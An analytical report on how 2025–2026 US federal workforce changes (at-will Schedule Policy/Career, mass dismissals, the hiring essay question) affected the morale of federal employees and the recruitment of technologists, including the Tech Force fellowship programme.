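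This specialist gains more from the better ranking than they lose from no longer having the right to an independent appeal. Someone whose manager had given them an unfairly low rating would not benefit overall. If the agency abolished all three posts, as GSA did with every post at 18F, the ranking would protect no one under either set of rules.

The specialist would have much less job protection after a promotion into Schedule Policy/Career. The new administration could then dismiss the specialist without a layoff, a notice period or an appeal to the MSPB, so a candidate who trusts the present administration would also have to trust the next one.

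### Accountability and the fear of political dismissal

The administration's main reason for Schedule Policy/Career is that managers find it too hard to remove bad employees. The June order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. The surveys measure beliefs, but those beliefs matter because a manager who expects to fail may never try. They are weaker support for Schedule Policy/Career itself, because it covers so few of the employees those supervisors manage.

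Kupor also argues that elected leaders need officials who will carry out their policies. He says employees can hold any political views, but agencies need a way to remove those whose views stop them from following lawful orders. For example, an administration with a new AI policy could reasonably want its chief AI officers to implement it.

OPM adds that appeals are fairly new to the civil service. When Congress introduced hiring by merit in 1883, it left agencies free to dismiss people for almost any reason. Veterans gained the right to appeal against dismissal only in 1944, and other employees later. The reformers of 1883 reasoned that a politician would gain little by firing an opponent if a competitive examination decided who got the vacancy. But this reasoning is weak when an administration wants to silence an official or shrink an agency, because it can then gain from a dismissal without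 filling the post.

Everett Kelley, the president of AFGE, called the June order an attempt to let agencies fire people for political reasons, and said that employees who once felt able to report waste and mismanagement would now be afraid to. His union also objected to the bonus pool, which it said could reward those who pursued the administration's aims while others risked being fired. If Kelley is right, a security engineer who reports a serious flaw in a system that political appointees want to launch could be fired for it.

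Of the 40,500 public comments on the February rule, 94% opposed it and 5% supported it. These percentages are weak evidence of general opinion, because people who object to a rule are more likely to comment and campaigns can inflate the numbers. One commenter claimed to represent 3,200 submissions.

Most technologists from private companies have only ever worked at will, so they may find at-will employment less alarming than career officials do. OPM also draws the comparison with private employers. But a technologist who accepts a lower federal salary partly in exchange for job security has more reason to object.

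### What applicants can find out

There is little direct evidence on whether applicants know about these rules, but some agencies disclose them in job postings. OPM recommends that agencies tell applicants when a Schedule Policy/Career job is at will, and the Partnership found its 137 postings through these disclosures. NIST mentioned the trial year and the certificate in its notices. A careful applicant for one of these jobs could learn of the risk before applying, but this does not show how many applicants read the notices closely or changed their minds.

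The Partnership warns that the new category may discourage good applicants. It cites its earlier finding that many state personnel officials think at-will employment makes government jobs less attractive. These officials deal with candidates regularly, but their opinion is not direct evidence of what candidates think. The Partnership also points out that people hired into the category typically cannot receive student loan assistance or recruitment and relocation bonuses, which could deter even a recent computer science graduate who has never heard of the MSPB.

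The appeal rules are probably less well known than Schedule Policy/Career, which drew 40,500 comments. OPM received about 1,250 comments on its plan to take over layoff appeals, 99% of them opposed. Most people outside government are more likely to have heard about the 2025 firings than about either rule. If so, the rules may have deterred few applicants so far, and repealing them might not reassure many.

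## What happened to job applications and morale

In 2025 government employers received a smaller share of students' applications on Handshake, a US job site for students and recent graduates. Federal employees also became much less satisfied with their jobs, according to Gallup's quarterly survey of a panel of workers. These sources provide the best evidence on applicants and current employees, but it is harder to show that qualified technologists became less willing to apply, because a hiring freeze reduces applications even if it deters nobody.

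### Students turned to government before the cuts

Federal jobs were becoming more popular with students before 2025, especially those with technical skills. Handshake, a job site for students, reported that federal employers posted 22% more full-time jobs on the site in the year to August 2023 than in the year before, and that total applications to them more than doubled. The average federal opening drew 55% more applications, compared with a rise of 38% across all industries. For software developers, applications per opening nearly tripled at federal employers and roughly doubled elsewhere. Cybersecurity students sent about 10% of their applications to federal employers, compared with about 3% for students as a whole.

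These figures are mostly per opening, so extra vacancies cannot explain the rise. Part of it might come from extra recruiting, since the average federal employer messaged about 24% more students that year.

The trend continued with the next graduating class. Handshake's *Catching up with the Class of 2024* (2024) found that government jobs received 7.4% of the full-time applications final-year students made between August and March, up from 5.5% for the class of 2023. Students also applied for more jobs overall, an average of 21 each compared with 14 a year earlier, so government applications per student roughly doubled.

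Handshake thought that students were moving away from technology and professional services because those industries were hiring less. Fortune (2024) cited an earlier Handshake finding that the number of technology students applying to government employers had more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Job security was part of the appeal of government work. In Handshake's March 2024 survey of 2,687 students about to graduate, 76% said they would be more likely to apply for a job that offered stability, a larger share than chose salary or location. One student with an offer from a federal agency was thankful not to have to worry "about being laid off". Anyone who started a permanent federal job in the summer of 2024 would probably still have been on probation in February 2025.

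### The fall in 2025

Attridge (2025), in *Survey*, reported from a Handshake study that government's share of job applications from the class of 2025 fell by more than one percentage point, the largest drop for any sector except technology. Attridge linked the drop to the federal job cuts. Stability still mattered to 70% of the students, second only to location.

The timing makes the fall hard to interpret. If Handshake again counted applications from August to March, about 70% of that period came before President Trump took office. If students applied at a steady rate and changed their behaviour only after the inauguration, the government's share would have had to drop by more than three points in the last ten weeks to lower the average for the whole period by one point. That is possible, but some of the fall may have come before the inauguration.

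The starting point is also unclear because some later figures put the class of 2024 at 5.5% instead of 7.4%. Someone probably attached the previous year's figure to the wrong class, since Handshake's original report and Government Executive's *The class of 2024 is applying to more government jobs* both give 5.5% for the class of 2023 and 7.4% for the class of 2024. Handshake might also have changed which employers it counted as government, in which case the two figures would not be comparable.

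The choice of starting figure affects how bad 2025 looks. If the share interested in government fell by just over one point from 7.4%, it would be a little over 6% for the class of 2025, still higher than for the class of 2023. If it fell by the same amount from 5.5%, it would be about 4.5%, the lowest of the three years. The table uses the original figure.

| Graduating class | Share of applications to government | Average applications per student by March | Government applications per student | Applications per job, all employers |
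|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.5% | 14 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 2024 | 7.4% | 21 | 1.6 | Not given |
| 2025 | Just over 6% | About 25 | About 1.6 | 20.8 |
| 2026 | Not given | Not given | Unknown | 23 |

The fourth column is approximate because it multiplies the two before it. It suggests that the average student in the class of 2025 applied for about as many government jobs as the average student a year earlier. The government's share of applications fell because students sent their additional applications elsewhere. Government jobs therefore became less appealing relative to other jobs, but this is a milder decline than if students had refused en masse to apply.

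*What 2025 taught us about the labor market*, by Handshake's head of economic research (Tarnowski, 2026), reports that government employers cut their job postings more sharply in 2025 than any other group because of hiring freezes. Technology companies posted 9% fewer jobs. Of the computer science students due to graduate in 2026, 70% were pessimistic about their careers, and nearly 30% would have chosen a different subject had they known what was coming. Tarnowski does not report what share of the class of 2026's job applications went to government.

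There seem to be no figures published since the cuts on technology students' applications for federal jobs, and the most detailed figures still date from 2023. The weak job market for these students could counteract the cuts' deterrent effect, because graduates with no other offers may accept insecure jobs they would otherwise refuse.

*Facing a Tough Job Market, Class of 2025 Responded Accordingly*, by Gray, also reports a decline, based on a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey of 1,479 students about to graduate. Fewer than in earlier classes said they were going to work for the federal government, though more planned to join the armed forces. The survey took place in April and May 2025, after the February dismissals, so its timing is better than Handshake's. But students' plans depend partly on which jobs are available, and by then most agencies were not hiring.

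All this evidence concerns students. The mid-career engineers and AI researchers whom the old US Digital Service and the institute wanted to hire are unlikely to look for work on a student job site.

### Fewer vacancies or fewer willing applicants

A hiring freeze can reduce the total number of applications even if nobody becomes less willing to work for the government. If agencies advertise 1,000 software jobs one year, a freeze cuts that to 500 the next, and each job attracts 20 applications in both years, the total falls from 20,000 to 10,000.

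Something similar happened in Canada, where the government was also cutting its workforce. Applications for federal jobs there fell by almost 30%, to fewer than 735,000 in the year to March 2026, according to HRD's *Federal job applications plunge nearly 30%*. But postings fell by close to 40%, so each one attracted about a sixth more applications on average than before.

Interest in federal jobs reportedly fell by 40% in 2025, while interest in state and local government jobs rose by more than 30%. Students may have turned to more secure employers with a similar public purpose, but the federal hiring freeze would have produced the same pattern by itself, because it closed federal vacancies and left state and local ones open.

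A hiring freeze can also reduce applications indirectly. McKinsey's *Attracting Gen Z talent into US public service* quotes Handshake's finding that the best predictor of whether a student applies for a government job is whether someone contacted them first, through a message, an event or a friend. An agency that cannot hire has little reason to send recruiters to careers fairs, so students who would have applied after meeting a recruiter may never consider it.

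Applications per vacancy is a better measure of interest than total applications, but it can still mislead. If the number of vacancies halves and the same people apply for those that remain, each job should attract more applications than before, so a constant number per job could mean that interest has fallen. The number also rises when students apply for more jobs everywhere. Between the classes of 2023 and 2026, average applications per job across all employers on Handshake rose from 11 to 23, so a federal job that drew 20 applications in both years would have gone from above average to below average.

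The most useful measure would be the change in applications per federal vacancy, compared with the change for similar jobs elsewhere. Handshake published this comparison for software developers in 2023, but there does not seem to be an equivalent for 2025 or 2026. One split by occupation would do much to show whether political turnover and the cuts deterred technologists from applying. Applicant quality would matter too, because five applicants who can do the work are worth more than 40 who cannot.

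Offer acceptance would be even better evidence in one respect, because it depends much less on the number of vacancies. A candidate who completes several interviews and then refuses the job has shown real interest in it, and the agency can ask why they refused. Gray reports that, nationally, the class of 2025 received fewer job offers than the class before and accepted a higher proportion of them, but does not separate federal offers from others. In such a weak job market, even an unchanged federal acceptance rate might be a sign of trouble.

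The government could probably fill much of this gap itself. OPM's *Federal Recruitment* (2026) gives a daily count of vacancies, which was 13,473 on 9 November 2026, and shows a 7.5% change, apparently an increase, in the number of jobs announced in the 2026 financial year. It gives no matching count of applicants, though OPM presumably has one because it runs the website through which most people apply.

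### The essay question as a separate deterrent

Some people did not apply for federal jobs they wanted because of an essay question on the application. OPM's Merit Hiring Plan, published in 2025, added the question, which asked candidates how they would help advance the president's executive orders. Unions including AFGE sued, calling it a loyalty test. FedScoop reported that four federal workers and union members, in pseudonymous statements to the court, described potential applicants abandoning vacancies, including IT jobs, because of the question.

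Four statements from one side of a lawsuit cannot show how common this was. But the question had appeared in more than 33,000 job postings by late April 2026 and in about 48,000 by June, according to FedManager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays*. The unions also told the court that applicants could not skip the question, although the government had indicated that they could. OPM maintains that agencies select people for their qualifications and skills, not their "political affiliation".

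Someone who refuses to write the essay may still be willing to take an insecure job. If applications fell because of the essay question, removing it might reverse the decline, but stronger protection against dismissal would not.

Only some postings included the question. If OPM published the number of applicants for each posting, researchers could estimate the question's effect separately from that of the fear of dismissal by comparing similar jobs with and without it. They would have to account for the possibility that agencies used the question more for certain kinds of jobs.

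### What people still believe about government jobs

After the 2025 cuts, Americans still widely thought that public sector jobs offered stability and strong benefits. *How do Americans view government workers?* (Wall, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) found this in nationally representative surveys of about 1,700 people each, conducted in December 2025 and March 2026. But only 16% thought the jobs gave people meaningful discretion, and 11% thought they allowed creativity.

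These questions covered the whole public sector, in which teachers, police officers and other state and local employees far outnumber federal ones. A respondent could therefore have known about the federal dismissals and still reasonably called public employment stable. The results do suggest that some technologists have reasons to stay away that predate the cuts. Only 26% of respondents in March viewed public employees as innovative, and engineers may care about that more than most people.

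McKinsey's survey in June and July 2025 found that young people still saw job stability as an advantage of public service. Of the 236 respondents from Generation Z (roughly, people born from the late 1990s onwards), 87% said long-term job security would make them more interested in public service. This is weak evidence that security matters more than other benefits, because respondents could say yes to all of them, and flexible working (90%), better healthcare (89%) and a larger retirement contribution (87%) scored about as high.

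Young adults were aware of the cuts. In a September 2025 online survey by the Partnership for Public Service, about 60% of people aged 18 to 34 said that federal layoffs or funding cuts had affected them or someone they knew, compared with 33% of people aged 65 or over. Disapproval of how the government was managed also grew among people aged 18 to 29, with 62% saying it was going in the wrong direction in April 2025 and 70% saying so six months later.

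Yet the Partnership also found that 48% of people aged 18 to 34 thought presidents should be able to fill any federal job with people who agreed with their policies, up from 25% a year earlier. Many young people evidently disliked how the government was run but weren't attached to a permanent, politically neutral civil service. The loss of job protections may matter less to them than career officials assume.

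### Morale among federal employees

*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, by the economists Fenizia and Makridis (2026), is the most careful study of how people responded to the changes, and it concerns existing employees. It uses Gallup panel data from the start of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, with 17,569 responses from federal employees and 62,515 from state and local government employees, whom the federal changes did not cover.

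Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than another. If satisfaction fell by 0.5 units among federal employees and by 0.1 among state and local employees, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.4. Subtracting the second group's change removes influences common to both, such as inflation or the national mood. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together, as they closely did from 2022 to 2024. The preferred estimates also compare the same people over time, so changes in who answered the survey are less likely to distort them.

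Most results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the second quarter of 2025, job satisfaction among federal employees was 0.40 standard deviations lower than it would otherwise have been. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an employee from the middle of the distribution to a point where only about a third of people are less satisfied. Engagement, which Gallup measures with 12 questions on matters such as recognition, purpose and opportunities to learn, fell by 0.17 standard deviations. For comparison, programmes designed to raise engagement improved it by 0.29 on average in a review the paper cites.

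Satisfaction recovered only slightly and was still 0.30 below its expected level in early 2026. Engagement regained about half of what it had lost. Burnout rose by about 0.2 at its peak and remained somewhat high.

In early 2025, the share of federal employees actively looking for another job rose eight percentage points more than the share of state and local employees doing so. That was a large change, given that only about 14% of federal employees in the whole sample were looking. By the second half of the year, the gap had disappeared.

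Gallup's own summary, *What 2025 Federal Reforms Did to Worker Engagement* by Makridis and Lloyd, is more positive, concluding that employees' experiences had "largely rebounded" by the last quarter of 2025. That is fair for job searching and reasonable for engagement, where the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, but it doesn't fit satisfaction. At the low point, federal employees were about 15 percentage points less likely than their state and local counterparts to be highly satisfied, and the gap afterwards stayed between 10 and 15 points.

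Fear of losing the job was probably only part of the reason. Trust in leadership fell by 0.34 standard deviations in the second quarter, and employees also felt less respected and less connected to their organisation. When Fenizia and Makridis controlled for whether employees felt connected and believed their organisation cared about them, the estimated falls in engagement and satisfaction became much smaller. The order to return to the office made little difference to the results. Separately, the Partnership for Public Service surveyed 11,083 federal employees and found some of the lowest engagement and satisfaction at national security and diplomatic agencies, even though their work was closer to the administration's priorities.

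### Did unhappy employees stop looking for work?

Data from Indeed, a large jobs website, are less consistent with the idea that employees soon stopped looking for other jobs. Federal workers applied for more jobs there in early 2025, and with unprecedented urgency. Their applications later declined but remained far above historical levels, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm. A later analysis by the lab showed that more federal workers applied for jobs in October, after the government shutdown began, than in the weeks just before it.

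The Gallup and Indeed figures could both be right. Gallup asks whether a person is looking for a job at all, while Indeed counts activity on its own site, so a few very active applicants can raise its figures. Indeed's figures also lack the comparison with state and local employees that Fenizia and Makridis use.

Deferred resignation could also explain why job searching rose and then fell. Some people who had accepted the offer may have answered Gallup's survey in the spring, while they were still on the federal payroll. Job searching would then have fallen as they left, even if those who stayed never changed their minds. Fenizia and Makridis conclude that worse attitudes did not lead to a sustained departure of staff. Given how many people had taken the resignation offer, it seems safer to say that those who remained were not still trying to leave in unusual numbers.

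### Differences by party and length of service

The effects depended heavily on employees' politics. Republicans barely changed on any of the four main measures. Among Democrats and Independents, satisfaction fell by about 0.5 standard deviations. Engagement fell most sharply among Independents, by about 0.35 standard deviations, and their job searching rose the most, by about ten percentage points. Democrats' engagement fell less abruptly but showed little sign of recovering by early 2026.

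All three groups worked under the same dismissal rules, so differences in legal protection cannot explain this. Republicans may have approved of the changes, trusted the people making them, or thought they were less likely to lose their jobs. The panel had only about 1,000 federal responses per quarter, roughly 25% of them from Republicans, so the estimates for each party are less certain than those for the whole workforce.

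Fenizia and Makridis found that Democrats became far unhappier than Republicans but did not leave at a detectably higher rate. This is evidence against the idea that departures greatly changed the partisan mix of existing staff in the first year, although a small shift might not show up in a sample of this size.

Length of service made less difference, except to burnout, which rose by about 0.4 standard deviations among employees with less than three years' service and much less among the others. The authors suggest that newer employees had smaller pensions, fewer established relationships and more doubt about their future.

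### From employees to recruits

As at the cybersecurity agency, people already committed to a federal job may accept risks that would deter outsiders. So the return of job searching to normal levels is only weak evidence that outsiders are still willing to apply.

The comparison can also exaggerate the deterrent. An employee who took a permanent job in 2020 has lost security they thought they had, and people often resent losing something more than never having had it. Someone who joins in 2026 knows about the cuts and can decide whether the job is still worth taking. Those who accept will tend to mind insecurity least, and they might be quite satisfied.

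New employees are the group in the study most similar to recruits, so their rise in burnout is concerning. But they joined before the cuts and were the most exposed to the February dismissals. Fenizia and Makridis do not report separate results for technologists. If one federal employee in twenty were a technologist, the panel would include only about 50 each quarter, too few for a reliable estimate.

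The political results may apply better to outsiders, who can dislike an administration as easily as employees can. Democrats and Independents made up almost three-quarters of the federal employees in the sample. If private-sector technologists reacted as these employees did, the government would have lost appeal with most potential recruits but kept it with Republicans. This is a guess, because no one has surveyed those technologists.

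Low morale among government employees can discourage people they know from applying. In McKinsey's survey, 85% of Generation Z respondents said they would be more interested in a public service job if a friend, mentor or other close contact had worked in it. An engineer who has been miserable at an agency for a year is unlikely to recommend it. Low morale could therefore keep deterring applicants after the dismissals stop, especially for teams that recruit through personal networks.

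### The forecast of a lost generation

The Partnership for Public Service and other critics of the cuts warned that the government would lose a generation of young workers, including both employees who had already been pushed out and students who would now never apply.

The age figures support the claim about employees. The under-30 share fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. The workforce itself shrank by 12% between September 2024 and January 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. Multiplying the shares by the totals shows that the number of employees under 30 fell from about 206,000 to 161,000, a loss of about 45,000, or 22%.

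Dismissals account for some of the drop in the under-30 share. *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026) reports GAO's finding that probationary employees left at a higher rate in 2025 than the workforce as a whole. A shortage of new jobs probably accounts for much of the rest. Some employees turn 30 every year, so the share falls unless the government hires enough younger people to replace them. It hired 122,598 people between January 2025 and January 2026, about half the usual number, and the number of student trainees also fell sharply. With hiring this low, the under-30 share would have dropped even if students had remained as interested in federal jobs as before.

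The claim about future applicants is much harder to test with these figures, because young people were scarce in the government long before 2025. They made up 19.4% of the American labour force in 2025, more than twice their share of federal jobs. In a Partnership survey that Government Executive reported in 2024, 68% of people aged 18 to 34 said they had never considered a non-military federal job, so most of that age group were not prospective applicants even before the cuts.

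The fall in the share of employees under 30 need not be permanent, either. If the workforce stayed at its January 2026 size, returning the share to 8.9% would take about 20,000 more young employees. The government could easily hire that many if it went back to hiring 250,000 people a year. People who stayed away at 23 can also join at 35, when they would have more of the experience that digital teams have usually wanted.

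The administration now wants more young workers. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Rogelberg (2026) that close to half of federal employees were within ten years of retirement age, so the government faced a "major demographic challenge" even if it did nothing else. If the share of employees under 30 is still near 8% after agencies have hired normally for two or three years, the forecast will look much stronger than it does now.

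## Tech Force, the attempt to recruit technologists after the cuts

OPM announced the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025, near the end of a year in which federal agencies lost about 17,000 more technology staff than they hired. The programme places technologists in agencies for two years, and OPM wanted about 1,000 in the first cohort, most of them early in their careers. It is the closest available test of whether high pay and short terms can overcome a reputation for instability, though an imperfect one, because OPM offered far more money than earlier fellowships had and launched the programme when the job market was poor for young programmers.

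### What the programme offers

Recruits, whom OPM calls fellows, earn $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). OPM probably rounded the upper figure, since the ceiling on most federal salaries in 2026 was $197,200. Fortune (2025) reported that applicants need no degree or minimum work experience.

Most Tech Force fellows enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the General Schedule. The US Digital Corps, an older fellowship for early-career technologists, hires at GS-9 with a starting salary of $86,000 in Washington, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The lowest Tech Force salary is about 74% higher. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the usual experience of a GS-14 employee, and that their pay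 might affect morale in the teams they joined.

OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and had about 40 by May 2026. The companies offer training and mentoring, and lend some of their managers to lead teams. The managers take unpaid leave but may keep their unvested shares, an arrangement the Justice Department approved in March 2026. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules would guard against conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department's policy, *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), bars fellows from working on matters that directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.

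Agencies usually assess candidates for their own vacancies, but OPM chose "pooled hiring" for Tech Force, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Applicants take a technical test supplied by an outside company, and those who pass go through a résumé review and an interview. OPM puts those who succeed on a list that all participating agencies can use. An agency chooses people from the list, interviews them again if it wishes, makes offers, runs background checks and pays salaries from its own budget.

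### Why it does not promise security

The Commerce Department hires fellows into the excepted service for up to two years. It can extend the term to four years if the programme still needs them, but its policy gives them no right to another federal job afterwards. It can end a fellowship early for misconduct, poor performance or "administrative reasons", or because the project is finished. A fellow earning $150,000 a year whose project ended after 14 months could lose $125,000 in salary for the remaining ten months of a two-year term.

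As with the old digital-service terms, two years is probably too short for most fellows to gain protection against dismissal, and even four years is too short to qualify for the basic pension. Fellows do get health insurance and can join the government's retirement savings plan.

OPM answers that fellows will easily find good jobs elsewhere. But Kupor told FedScoop at the launch that the partner companies had made no firm agreement to hire former fellows. The managers on loan are better protected because they can return to their companies.

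Short terms reduce one kind of political risk, since a two-year fellowship that starts before 20 January 2027 will end before the next presidential inauguration. Fellows who accept an extension or want a permanent job will also have to consider the next administration.

### The first cohort, month by month

OPM hoped to have 1,000 fellows in place as early as the end of March 2026. In January it extended the application deadline by more than two weeks because of "tremendous interest", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Too few completed applications could also have been a reason to extend it. Around the new deadline of 2 February, the government's chief information officer said there were 6,000 applications.

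The other figures come mainly from four sources: Electronic Specifier's *US draws 25,000 applicants for Trump’s Tech Force AI hiring drive*, whose "applicants" had only registered an interest; Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*; FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026); and Kupor's memo to agencies, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026).

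| Date | Interest and applications | Qualified candidates | Fellows at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the launch | About 25,000 registered interest | None yet | None |
| January 2026 | Over 35,000 had expressed interest | None yet | None |
| March 2026 | Just under 10,000 applications | First two lists, size not given | None |
| Mid-April 2026 | Not given | Over 700, on three lists | None |
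| Late May 2026 | Not given | About 200 hired | 10 |
| June 2026 | Not given | 911 available to agencies | About 60 |
| November 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 500 |

Fewer than a third of the people who expressed interest had applied by March. Registering interest took far less effort than applying, so this gap does not show that the others had second thoughts about the government. The programme still had almost ten applicants for each place. In June, 911 candidates were available, about one for every eleven people who had applied by March, so either the screening was strict or many applicants were weak.

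In May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 fellows to be at work within a month and 300 to 500 by the end of the summer (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). The June figure fell short of 100. The programme had reached 500 by mid-November, about two months late. It had added about 440 fellows in five months, and at that rate would reach 1,000 in about May 2027.

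No public figures show how many candidates refused an offer, withdrew while waiting or left after starting. It is also unclear whether all 200 people "hired" by late May had accepted their offers. In its June memo, OPM asked agencies to track offers and "declinations", so the government may have the data. An acceptance rate would be better evidence of a deterrent than any of the figures in the table.

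### Slow agencies or reluctant candidates

Kupor said in January that he was not worried about agencies' demand for fellows and that "our big challenge is supply". He said officials at the tax agency would have taken 1,000 people the next day. By June, however, OPM had 911 qualified candidates for Tech Force, about 15 for every fellow at work, and had to urge agencies to interview them.

Half of the 1,829 technology candidates counted in the memo were not in the Tech Force pools. Of that half, 369 had qualified for ordinary IT jobs at GS-9 or GS-11, and 549 came from CyberCorps, which pays for students' education in return for government service. The CyberCorps candidates' availability is weak evidence of whether job insecurity deters people, since they had agreed to work in government before they graduated.

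A long list can also conceal reluctance, because candidates stay on it after they have lost interest. The memo told agencies that moving quickly would help keep people interested. An engineer who passed the interview in March and received a private offer in May might have taken it because of the delay, the dismissals in the news, or both, and OPM could not tell which from the refusal alone.

Most of the evidence about the slow start points to the agencies. The memo asked them to deal with interview panels, job classification, funding, security checks and the capacity to bring in new staff. By late May, the housing department had only just begun background checks on the people it had chosen, although its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, was impressed by the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer,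 complained in June that it took too long to bring in people the programme had already found.

Hiring was also slow for jobs outside technology. By the end of 2025, the IRS had hired only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it wanted to process tax returns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The Institute for Law & AI predicted much of this before OPM released the first lists. Excepted hiring can be fast, but security clearances typically take two to six months or more, and agencies had received no extra money for the fellows. The institute recommended interim clearances, dedicated funding from Congress, and a matching system like the one that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. It did not include the 2025 cuts among the programme's main challenges.

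The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which ended in 2025, had a similar design to Tech Force, in which OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whom to hire. Over its last ten years, an average of half the finalists did not get a federal job. Tech Force had found between 911 and about 1,100 qualified candidates by June, depending on whether OPM's list still included the people already hired. If no one qualified after that, the 500 people at work in November were 45% to 55% of all qualified candidates. The true share is probably lower because OPM was still recruiting. Still, losing half the qualified candidates would be normal for this kind of programme.

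The older programme charged agencies $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which deterred some of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* points out that pooled hiring has an uneven record under several administrations.

### The dispute over veterans' preference

OPM applies veterans' preference to the Tech Force lists, so qualified veterans come ahead of other candidates. In July 2026 Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud software, complained on LinkedIn that Tech Force had made his team offer jobs to all the veterans before it could consider anyone else. He feared for his programme if it could not hire people with private-sector experience of cloud services.

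After a GSA official criticized veterans' preference in federal hiring, the agency put him on leave and said it had "zero tolerance" for comments that disparaged veterans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026). He returned on 27 August, about a month later, MeriTalk reported. His suspension might worry a technologist considering a federal job more than veterans' preference does.

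Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service told Nextgov/FCW that agencies had more freedom than Waterman's post implied. When she worked in government, she helped run a programme that tested everyone's skills first and applied veterans' preference only among those who passed. Tech Force also tests skills first, but its tests are broad, so a veteran who is a good software engineer could pass them without the cloud experience Waterman needed.

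Mattingley also thought that the loss of human resources staff in the 2025 cuts was probably slowing federal hiring. If she is right, the cuts hurt recruitment by removing people who process applications, apart from any effect on whether technologists wanted to apply. Kupor said that OPM had needed to clear up "confusion" among agencies' human resources officials about which rules applied to Tech Force.

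One of those rules usually gives laid-off federal employees priority for jobs they qualify for. Kupor said the rule did not cover Tech Force because of the type of appointment. Technologists laid off in 2025 could apply, but they had no advantage over other applicants.

### A hard time to be a junior programmer

Tech Force drew almost ten applicants for each place, but many young people had few other options, so this is weak evidence that the turmoil had done little harm. The unemployment rate for college graduates aged 22 to 27 reached 5.6% at the end of 2025, up from 4.2% in mid-2023, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year* (Rogelberg, 2026). A job paying at least $150,000 is attractive to an unemployed graduate even if it might end early.

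A Pentagon cybersecurity apprenticeship drew a similar response in July 2026. The Pentagon closed applications early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many beginners were evidently willing to work for the government. Some may have applied despite worrying about losing the job.

OPM therefore cannot tell from the number of applicants whether people were deterred from applying. If 10,000 people applied to Tech Force but 15,000 would have applied without the 2025 dismissals, the programme would look popular either way. OPM would need to compare it with a similar offer made before the cuts. The obvious one is the Digital Corps, which last recruited a class in 2024. If the Digital Corps had recruited again in 2026 at the same salary, a fall in applications would have suggested a deterrent effect,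 particularly in such a poor job market. But it took no new class in 2025 because of the hiring freeze, and still had not taken one by May 2026.

Tech Force provides even less evidence about experienced technologists, who were the old US Digital Service's main recruits. A 40-year-old engineer with a good job and unvested shares has much more to lose than a new graduate. The managers from partner companies are experienced, but they can keep their shares and return to their employers, so they take little of the risk that might deter others their age. In late May, about 15 of them were waiting to be matched with an agency, and the first expected to start the following week.

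Location may matter as well. All three Tech Force pools in the June memo were for jobs in the Washington area, which would put off some people in Seattle or San Francisco regardless of politics.

Tech Force does, however, compare well in size with its predecessors. It brought in about 500 people within a year of its launch, after the worst publicity that federal employment had received in decades. President Biden's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 class. The Tech Force total is hard to reconcile with the prediction that government would never again attract technical talent, but it is consistent with the view that government now has to pay more or accept less experience.

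### "Unequivocally no"

In September 2025, before Tech Force existed, Kupor was asked whether nine months of turmoil had hurt the government's pitch to recruits. He replied that "the answer is unequivocally no". Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump’s OPM director wants to attract tech talent* reported his reasons. Long-serving OPM staff had told him that people joined the government for stability. He doubted this was still true, since no employer now offers a job for life, and he did not find it "a very compelling narrative". He thought the government should talk about the size of its problems and the skills people could take with them when they left.

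He developed the argument in March 2026, telling Federal News Network that he did not think young people planned 30- or 40-year careers with any employer. If he is right, weaker job protection matters little to most recruits, because they would have left before they needed it. The argument fits Tech Force fairly well, since someone who wants two years of interesting work and then a job at Nvidia has little use for a pension or a place in the retention ranking.

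Tech Force's two-year term fits less well with Handshake's surveys, in which most students said that stability would attract them to a job. Shriver and Michelle Amante, of the Partnership for Public Service, told Nextgov/FCW that young people often came to government looking for both stability and a mission. Shriver added that stability need not mean a job for life. A two-year fellow may not care whether the job would last ten years, but will certainly care about losing it after five months, which is roughly when some of the people dismissed in February 2025 lost theirs.

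Amante's main objection was that the administration had told young people they were dispensable and would not easily convince them that it now valued them. Kupor had no recruitment results to answer her with in September 2025. He has some now, but without the number of refused offers, they don't justify a word as strong as "unequivocally".

Kupor also said in that interview that he did not see pay as the "overarching problem". Three months later, OPM launched a fellowship that paid at least 74% more than the existing one. OPM may have offered more just to compete with technology companies. But because it did not try a lower salary, nobody can tell how many of the 500 fellows would have joined without the extra money.

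The argument does not fit Victor Udoewa, a designer who specialised in involving the public in designing services. He entered government through a fellowship in 2009 and worked for several agencies before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recruited him in 2023. The agency dismissed him as a probationary employee in February 2025, brought him back while lawsuits were under way, fired him again, and then told him that he had been laid off. He told Nextgov/FCW that he had expected to spend the rest of his life there. He had stayed in public service because he felt it was his calling.

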